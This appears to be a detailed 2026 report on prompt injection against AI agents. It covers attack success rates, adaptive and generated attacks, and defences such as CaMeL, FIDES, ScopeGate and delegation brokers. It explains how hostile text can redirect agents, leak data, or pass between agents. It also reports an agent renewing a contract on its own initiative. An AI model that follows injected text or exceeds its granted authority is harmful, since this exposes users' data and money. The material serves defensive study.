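Let $x_i(a)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds in scenario $i$, and 0 if it fails. A test of $n$ scenarios with one fixed attack $a_0$ measures

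$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i(a_0)$$

A real attacker can choose from a larger set of attacks $A$ and needs only one of them to work. The rate for that attacker is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in A} x_i(a)$$

If $a_0$ is in $A$, the second figure is at least as high as the first and can be much higher. For GPT-5 Mini without any defence, the first was 0 per cent and the second was 75 per cent. A useless filter added to that model would therefore have got a perfect score in a test that used only the fixed attack.

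Developers also know the fixed attacks in advance and often use such examples to design or train a defence, which can then learn to recognise little else. Doing well on familiar cases is less useful against an attacker, who can switch to other cases, than in most uses of machine learning. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

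Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of altered images gave protection that soon failed. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, and even then only against the kinds of attack used. A defence that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against others.

### Attack rates for models in 2026

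Developers now publish more demanding tests in the system cards that accompany new models, and the measured rates of successful attacks have dropped sharply. When Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, worked in a browser, attacks succeeded 80.41 per cent of the time without extra safeguards and 7.43 per cent with them. For Claude Mythos Preview, whose card Anthropic published in April, the rates were 0.68 per cent (one success in 148) without the safeguards and zero with them. These figures come from hugobowne's summary of the card in *Prompt Injection Robustness*.

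In July, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder reports. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8, 2.6 per cent for Mythos 5 and 2.8 per cent for Fable 5. Gray Swan is independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic published these results. Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully".

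Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites Fable 5's card as reporting that adaptive attacks on programming work succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for the weakest point instead of sampling at random. OpenAI makes a similar point in a September note on the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

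Progress on injection does not always extend to other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. But the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and Anthropic warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that the system card for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic has since released, also covers injection.

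A model's failure rate also depends on where it works. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted programming environment, according to VentureBeat, despite its poor results in a browser. OpenAI found a similar difference with GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat, but higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which are the ones that lead to cross-tool privilege escalation.

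These differences make it hard to compare companies that run different tests. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) avoids this by running 13 models from six providers through the same four AgentDojo settings. The models' behaviour varied substantially, and the study examines whether comparisons between them hold when the testing conditions change.

Google combines training with other protections. It added real-time screening for Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* by Future AGI, a software vendor. The model has been generally available to developers since 13 October 2026.

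### A 1 per cent chance, repeated

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For a 1 per cent success rate and 100 attempts, this gives

$$P_{100} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$$

or about 63 per cent. The attacker's chances pass one in two at the 69th attempt.

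Real attempts are not independent, so the formula, which assumes they are, can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reports that a single injection attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 79 per cent after eight attempts and almost 100 per cent after 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. These two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have included only a few scenarios.

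The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that one scenario in a hundred always falls to an attack and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1 per cent, as before, but after 100 attempts on each scenario it is still 1 per cent, not 63. In general, if scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$ and the average of these rates is $\bar{p}$, then

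$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The formula still assumes that repeated attempts on the same scenario are independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than it predicts. One of Nasr and colleagues' automated attackers did poorly at first and much better after a few rounds.

An email that works on one employee's assistant will probably also work on a colleague's, because both assistants use the same model. The attacker can also practise elsewhere first, as Radware's researchers did before their ShadowLeak email worked every time. The victim then receives only one attempt, the attacker's best text, which may be far more likely to succeed than the average attempt in a published test.

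### Training on a larger collection of attacks

Developers try to lower these rates by attacking their own models and training them on the attacks that work. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that collecting more such attacks does not always help. The researchers ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against small open models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

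The researchers trained separate copies of each model on the two collections. Each copy learned either by imitating correct behaviour or by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo pairs with three kinds of attack that had not appeared in training. The table gives the worst of the three results.

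| Model and training | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 (25.0%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

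Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents trained on the bigger collection were easier to hijack than agents trained on the smaller one in three of four tests. Zorz explains that the team chose the 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Both trained copies therefore withstood attacks on many tasks where the original had failed.

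The evidence against larger collections comes mainly from the first row. In the other rows, the results differ by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. For Llama-8B, the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those rows barely test the effect of size. Because the collections came from different generators, even the difference in the first row could be due to the content of the attacks rather than their number.

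He, Wang and colleagues think the content explains much of the gap. Each generator earns a reward when an attack works, so it can find one successful technique and keep rewording it. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these respond mostly to differences in wording.

To check this, the researchers used a language model to describe the techniques in each collection and condensed the descriptions into a list. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. If a generator had kept finding relevant new techniques, the grade should have risen as its collection grew. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the grade levelled off near 0.20, and for PISmith it stopped rising or fell after the first two rounds. This supports the explanation, but the grades come from a language model and cover only one family of attacks.

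PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attack generator an additional reward for variety:

$$r_{cov} = \Phi_{adv}\,(1 - ES)$$

Here $\Phi_{adv}$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and $ES$ is the grade for how fully known techniques explain the attack. A failed attack gets nothing from this reward, even if it is original, and a reworded copy of an old success gets almost nothing. The grade on unfamiliar attacks eventually reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B. According to Zorz, ready-made attacks worked on the resulting agents less than 0.5 per cent of the time, while attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 pairs.

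Hardening can also make an agent less useful. Llama-8B completed 40 per cent of ordinary tasks before training and 15 or 16 per cent after imitation training, so some of its resistance may have come from doing less. Qwen3-4B trained with PIPETTE completed slightly more tasks than the original model. These are all small models, and models from large developers may respond differently.

### Whether injection can be eliminated

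Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI have both said that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. The Centre's David C argued this on the grounds that current models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the security project OWASP, made much the same argument at a conference in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

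Nasr and colleagues' study is the best experimental support for this view, because the 12 defences worked in very different ways and adaptive attacks largely defeated all of them. But the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not prove that every future model must fail. David C's argument does not prove this either, since a model might learn the distinction well enough that attackers rarely find an exception.

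Supporters of hardening aim to make attacks rare and difficult. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family at the time. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Google DeepMind called for defences at every layer, from the model to the hardware that serves it. After internal testing uncovered a new class of attacks on its Atlas browser, OpenAI quickly released a retrained model and stronger safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

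The best evidence for hardening is the fall in the success rate of browser attacks on Claude, from 80.41 to 0.68 per cent between two models released about two months apart. Nasr and colleagues' results also offer some support. Their adaptive attack needed a median of 14 attempts to succeed against Llama 3.3 and 37 against MetaSecAlign, the version trained to resist injection. Adding PIGuard to MetaSecAlign raised the median to 93 and cut the attack's success rate to 64 per cent. These medians cover only the scenarios where the attack eventually worked. A few dozen automated attempts are easy to run, but each one gives a company a chance to notice the attack.

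These positions are compatible, and OpenAI holds both. It is harder to decide how much authority to give an agent whose attack success rate is low but not zero. A rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable if the worst an attack can do is spoil a flight search, but not if the agent can send out a company's customer records.

The value of hardening also depends on whether attackers can practise unnoticed. When they test attacks on a hosted model, its developer can look for repeated failures, block accounts and add the attempts to the next round of training. But attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, and if the model's weights are public, they can practise on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them.

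Fogel wants companies to monitor agents, stop them quickly, and put more effort into limiting what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. He also warns that familiar limits can fail. In some attacks, an allowlist helped the attacker because it already included the commands the agent needed.

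## CaMeL and other designs that take authority away from the model

Fogel's advice to limit what a hijacked agent can do calls for a different kind of defence from filters and training. Designers who follow it assume that hostile text will sometimes steer a model, so they write ordinary software around the model to restrict what that text can cause. Several papers on these designs build on CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, or compare their designs with it.

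### Two models and an interpreter

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. The software stores each of the quarantined model's answers under a name. The privileged model can use that name to have the answer displayed or passed on without reading it.

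*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, identifies a gap in this design and proposes CaMeL as a remedy. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. Someone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the document then goes to the attacker even though the planned steps haven't changed.

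CaMeL closes this gap by recording where every value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). An interpreter, which is ordinary code with no language model, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

The interpreter tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, the tags record the value's sources and who may read it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, but they only describe data, unlike Hardy's capabilities, which give their holder a right. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

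| Step in Bob's request | What carries it out | What hostile text in the notes can change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | Privileged model, from the user's request alone | Nothing |
| Find the meeting notes | Interpreter, through a file search | Nothing |
| Extract the address and the document's name | Quarantined model | Either value, but the interpreter tags both as coming from the notes |
| Fetch the document | Interpreter | Which document it fetches |
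| Check the policy | Interpreter | The values under review, but not the rule |
| Send the document | Interpreter, if the policy allows it | Nothing further |

If $d$ is the document and $r$ the recipient, a simple policy allows the last step only when

$$r \in \text{Readers}(d)$$

The attacker's address is not among the document's readers, so the interpreter refuses or asks the user. It does the same if the quarantined model misreads Bob's address. The tags show whose text caused a request, information that was missing from the request GitHub's server received.

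Under this policy, the interpreter has to interrupt the user if Bob doesn't yet have access to the document, which could be why he asked for it. An attacker could also leave the address alone and change the document's name to that of another file Bob is allowed to read. The policy would allow this, and Bob would get the wrong file, although nobody would gain access to anything new.

The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never see the notes.

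### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites that figure. The revised CaMeL paper reports 77 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reported a much larger loss of usefulness after running an adapted copy of CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The choice of model and the adaptation also affect these results, so CaMeL's design may not explain the whole shortfall.

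The policies account for some of the disagreement among CaMeL's task completion figures. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's simulated bank. A completion figure therefore means little unless the policies in force are reported with it.

Planning in advance is especially hard for agents that operate a screen, such as browser assistants, because what to click next depends on what the page shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to these agents. It restricts how the system may call the quarantined model and builds in redundant checks, rather than attempting to add CaMeL's data policies.

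### What CaMeL does not guarantee

CaMeL trusts whatever arrives as the user's request. Tallam and Miller warn that a crafted request can reach the planner through phishing. In SearchLeak, a clicked link supplied the request to Copilot. A CaMeL planner given that request would have planned from the attacker's words, and only CaMeL's policies could have stopped the theft.

An injection can also corrupt an answer without causing any extra action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers a plan that uses private notes to reply to an email. Hostile text in the email cannot add a tool call, but it can make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply the plan was going to send anyway. CaMeL-style tags mark the reply as private because one of its inputs was private, so a policy can block it. The same policy would block a harmless reply that drew on the notes, unless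 someone approved it.

A program can leak private data without making a forbidden call. How many times it repeats a harmless request, whether it stops with an error, and how long it takes can all depend on that data, and an outsider may be able to observe them. Tallam and Miller suggest capping loops whose length depends on private data and making successful and failed steps look alike from outside.

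Garby and colleagues found gaps in the tracking. CaMeL tags a variable when the program takes a branch that changes it, but not when the program skips that branch, even though an unchanged variable can reveal just as much. The tracking also doesn't cover the software that reruns failed plans, so repeated refusals can gradually expose a secret. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that would rule out such gaps, and its designers called formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

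Garby and colleagues have since built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs of how labels spread. In the simulated bank, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, and Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its checks off. The proofs assume that the data is labeled correctly to begin with, so somebody still has to decide which sources to trust.

### FIDES and the tasks it refuses

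Microsoft's FIDES tries to preserve more of an ordinary agent's flexibility. CaMeL's planner commits to a program before any data arrives, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses each call after the previous one has finished. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how the system labels every piece of data with the people who may read it and the sources that could have written it. When an agent combines two items $x$ and $y$, the labels become

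$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(xy) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a summary of both. A simpler version of the second label has two values, trusted and untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is.

Two policies use these labels. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to act and the action's arguments come from trusted data. The other allows information to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the information. The second policy would not prevent an injection, but it would limit what one could leak.

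In an ordinary agent, one untrusted email would make the context untrusted and block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email's text in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can summarise the text into another variable, which the planner passes on without reading. The planner may also read a variable, but its context then takes on that variable's label.

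Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. The planner needs information from the emails to decide whether to create the entry. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may accept that answer because one bit cannot carry an attacker's instructions. A false yes could still put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

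Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using one of the benchmark's ready-made attacks. They reported that the attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policies off, and never with them on. They did not test an adaptive attack, but this matters less than it would for a filter, because the policies depend on labels and rewording an email does not change its label.

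The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With its policies enabled, FIDES completed an average of 50 per cent of the tasks across the four settings. That was 8 percentage points more than an ordinary agent with policies, but 34 points less than an unprotected one. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the variables better and raised FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies to 16 points.

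A better model cannot recover every lost task, because the policies forbid some of them. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks the action because the file is untrusted, even though the user asked the agent to follow it. In about 44 per cent of the banking tasks, 43 per cent of the Slack tasks and 5 per cent of the office tasks, the right calls depend on what the tools return.

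In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions from the planner because they were untrusted, but showed it their dates and amounts. The planner treated a large payment as suspicious without opening its description and changed the password. The task succeeded without breaking any policy, but the planner acted on less information than a careful person would want.

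### Six patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL and FIDES are general systems, but a company that needs an agent for one job can often use something simpler. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

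| Pattern | What it forbids | What becomes difficult or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model cannot see the results of its actions | Anything outside a fixed menu |
| Plan, then execute | Outside text cannot change the list of tool calls | Tasks whose next step depends on a result |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document cannot affect the handling of the others | Work that does not divide neatly by document |
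| Dual model | The model that reads outside text has no tools | Tasks in which an incoming message should set the next step |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL's pattern) | Outside text cannot change the program | Tasks the planner cannot write as a program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The user's wording does not remain in the context for later steps | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request |

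Map-reduce suits an assistant that gathers this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into including it, but they could have achieved the same result by sending a fake invoice.

Planning first gives weaker protection than it may appear to, because the plan fixes which tools are used but not the values they receive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan commits it to two harmless-looking commands, one to find files and one to move them. Hostile text could still influence which files it finds and where it moves them, including to a public network drive.

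The patterns also make a database assistant less capable. If the model never sees a query's results, it cannot check whether they answer the question and try another query if they don't.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to a whole session instead of the order of steps within it. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
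- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have two of these properties without supervision. If it needs all three in one session, a person or another reliable check has to approve what it does. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers changing things, so it would apply to the plugin that made a user's private GitHub repositories public.

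Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and holds a customer's details, so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but works in an isolated browser without the user's logins. An internal programming agent can change production systems, so it reads only material whose authorship the company has checked.

The rule excludes an assistant that reads strangers' emails, searches the mailbox and sends replies on its own. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some sought-after uses, such as background work in which asking a person would defeat the purpose. An agent may switch pairs during a session, for example by browsing first and then losing outside communication before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text the agent read while browsing stays in its context.

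### Authorising each call

Developers rarely write the tool-call loop themselves and instead use frameworks, which are packages of ready-made code for building agents. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit to see what each does by default after the model requests a tool call and before the tool runs.

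All three let the developer decide which tools the agent has. The title calls this a "capability gate", which is a looser use of the word than Hardy's. If $T$ is the set of available tools and the model requests tool $t$ with arguments $x$, the usual checks in LangChain amount to

$$t \in T \quad \text{and} \quad x \text{ has the right format}$$

An attacker's bank account number has the right format. The missing check would be that for every sensitive argument $k$,

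$$x_k \in A_{t,k}$$

where $A_{t,k}$ is the set of values that the company permits. None of the three frameworks makes this check by default. LangChain and LlamaIndex let developers add human approval. Stripe's toolkit can limit the kinds of action, and the access key sets further limits, but within them the public code passes on the amount, the customer and the redirect address that the model supplied. Mellafe Zuvic could not inspect what Stripe's own servers check, and describes the findings as design choices that leave work to the developer, not as vulnerabilities.

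ScopeGate, the remedy that the same paper proposes, sits between the model and the tools and puts each call through five stages.

| Stage | What must be true | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | A tool that nobody has approved |
| Authorization | Each restricted argument is on its allowlist | A payout to an unverified account |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number from zero to the limit | An excessive refund |
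| Idempotency | Trusted software has supplied a key that identifies repeats of the same request | The same payment going out again in a loop |
| Default deny | The call has passed every stage without an error | A malformed request that makes a check crash |

The model must not help write these rules. If it could add accounts to the allowlist, hostile text could cause it to add the attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic also bans using a model to draft the rules before the agent is deployed, although that would save work.

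In the demonstration, the researcher supplied a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code carried it out on a simulated payment system. With ScopeGate, the same request failed authorization because the account was not on the list.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. These attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, where an amount with the special value "not a number" passed the money check because testing whether that value is above the limit always returns false. In another test, a language model read ScopeGate's refusals and adjusted its requests over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate refused them all.

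The tests were small, and one researcher designed both the defence and most of the attacks on it. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate requests, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such requests would still allow ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The method also works best where someone can list the acceptable values beforehand, which is possible for a shop's own bank account but not for everyone its email assistant will need to answer.

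Such a gate appears to be most necessary for the cheaper models that companies use to save money when running agents. In a companion test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for the flagships. The attempts took place in a test environment, so these figures do not measure how often a real system would let the action through.

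### Limits that survive a handover

ScopeGate checks one agent's calls. When that agent passes work to another, the same limits must apply to the second agent, or it can exceed them, as happened with the clerk whose invoice agent was supposed to change nothing. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three frameworks for multi-agent work, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none restricted delegated authority by default. MCP's authorization rules gave partial protection, mainly by tying each token to one server, but they did not narrow a token's permissions when one agent delegated to another.

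Their remedy is a broker, a program that issues credentials and checks every tool call. When a main agent delegates a job, the broker exchanges its token for a new one that covers only that job, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. If $C_i$ is the set of actions that the token at step $i$ permits, then

$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$$

The clerk's subagent would receive a token for reading invoices, so the payment system would reject an attempt to approve one. The limit would no longer depend on the main agent repeating the clerk's sentence. The broker also logs the chain of delegation, so the company can trace an action back to the person who started it.

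In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked subagent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. The 1.5 average mostly reflects how small the researchers made the subtasks, because the broker allows exactly what the main agent delegated. More usefully, the average does not grow when the company adds systems. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

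Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They did not test the broker with a live model. The broker cannot help when the delegated task is itself dangerous, for example when a subagent that is allowed to pay an invoice sends the money to the wrong account.

That case calls for a record of where the account number came from, which CaMeL keeps for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their test, a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained hostile text, which the main and database agents handled as data without changing their plans. But the main agent put the summary into the sentence it sent to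 the notification agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request. The notification agent's planner then added a step to email an outside address.

Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure "boundary laundering", and it resembles the false labels that He, Chen and colleagues found in coding agents. The researchers had set no data policies, but a policy that trusts addresses given by the user would probably not have helped, because the attacker's address now appeared to come from the user.

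Multi-CaMeL addresses this failure by sending instructions and data between agents separately. The receiving planner reads only the instructions and refers to the data by name. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Ordinary CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, so the demonstrated failure is a stronger reason for the extra separation than the 0.2-point improvement. Multi-CaMeL made agents complete fewer tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

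The broker and multi-CaMeL correspond to the records of delegation and of origin that Surapani and colleagues want every call checked against.

### Who writes the policies

All these designs replace a decision by the model with a rule that someone has to write. The CaMeL paper concedes that users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison welcomed the design as the first credible defence he had seen that did not rely on more AI, but said that asking ordinary users to think about policies made him "deeply nervous". He has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's cloud permissions system confusing.

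Companies can employ specialists, but they also have more policies to write. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of connected services to accumulate duplicate and inconsistent policies. They recommend keeping policies in one place and writing them in a dedicated policy language, with reusable modules for common cases such as restricting sharing to within the company.

General rules can reduce the work of writing and maintaining policies. Costa and colleagues used three generic policies for all of AgentDojo's tools, but they also had to label the data, and the policies blocked some legitimate tasks. More specific rules would allow some of those tasks but would need more upkeep. Hardy's rule for opening a file also became more specific over time. The newer designs at least keep the rules outside the model, where people can test them like other code.

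### Wrong data in a permitted action

A permitted action can still be a mistake. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a fixed plan guarantees that one email goes to that manager. But hostile text in a calendar entry can change what the email says, and the manager may act on it because it comes from a colleague.

A stricter policy could require the message to come from trusted data, but this would rule out summaries of incoming email, which are much of what people want from an assistant. Restricting the form of an answer works for a date, a number or a yes-or-no answer, but the answer may still be false. For free text, the realistic aim is to limit the consequences. FIDES, for example, can allow untrusted text in the body of a message but never in the recipient field.

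OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, gives an example without an attacker. An invoice agent notices that a document-signing software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the rules, so ScopeGate's list of accounts and ceiling on amounts could let the payment through. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. A token limited to processing approved invoices should stop the payment, provided the payment system can tell a renewal from an invoice.

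### Approval by habit

When a rule cannot settle a case, most designs ask the user to approve the action. Approval is also the earliest fix in this history, adopted by Zapier in 2023. But people who see many approval requests stop reading them. Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail, and the CaMeL paper warns of user fatigue. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

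If an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack, the user would see a malicious request about once every 200 days. By then the user would have approved thousands of legitimate requests, and approving every request without reading it would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

One option is to ask the user for approval less often. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of checks. The agent can read open data after a basic check, needs light confirmation to change the user's own workspace if untrusted data is involved, and needs strong approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. This saves the user's attention for the decisions that matter, but someone still has to set the policy for each level.

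Another approach is to let the agent prepare the work and leave the final step to a person. In one of OpenAI's examples, a programming agent may fix a bug, run approved tests and open a draft of the change, but cannot merge it into the product. Reviewing a finished draft is a normal part of the job, unlike answering a pop-up halfway through a task. The reviewer can also see the actual result, whereas users attacked through the WhatsApp server saw only a phone number and the start of a message.

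Having a person approve drafts also has limits. OpenAI notes that even if someone approves a customer-service reply before it goes out, the agent has already read sensitive records, which could leak by another route. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters, and that reviewing an email is much harder by voice than on a desktop. Human review should therefore come after software has removed invisible characters and displayed the recipient in full.

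### What has reached products

By late 2026, several products contained parts of these designs, which correspond fairly well to Meta's three properties. GitHub's lockdown mode reduces untrusted input, a separate browser profile for Claude in Chrome removes access to private accounts, and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts outside communication. Users have to choose these settings, and each one takes away something they may want. Salesforce keeps all three properties and relies on the employee to confirm emails.

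There is less evidence that companies use the more complete designs. Tallam and Miller still described CaMeL as an academic prototype in July 2025. VotalAI says its commercial product, LLM Shield, enforces each agent's tool permissions outside the model, but the published test results come from a separate demonstration program. OpenAI's guide advises customers deploying agents to issue short-lived credentials for each task and to check authorization again at the system the action affects, but it does not show that they have done so.
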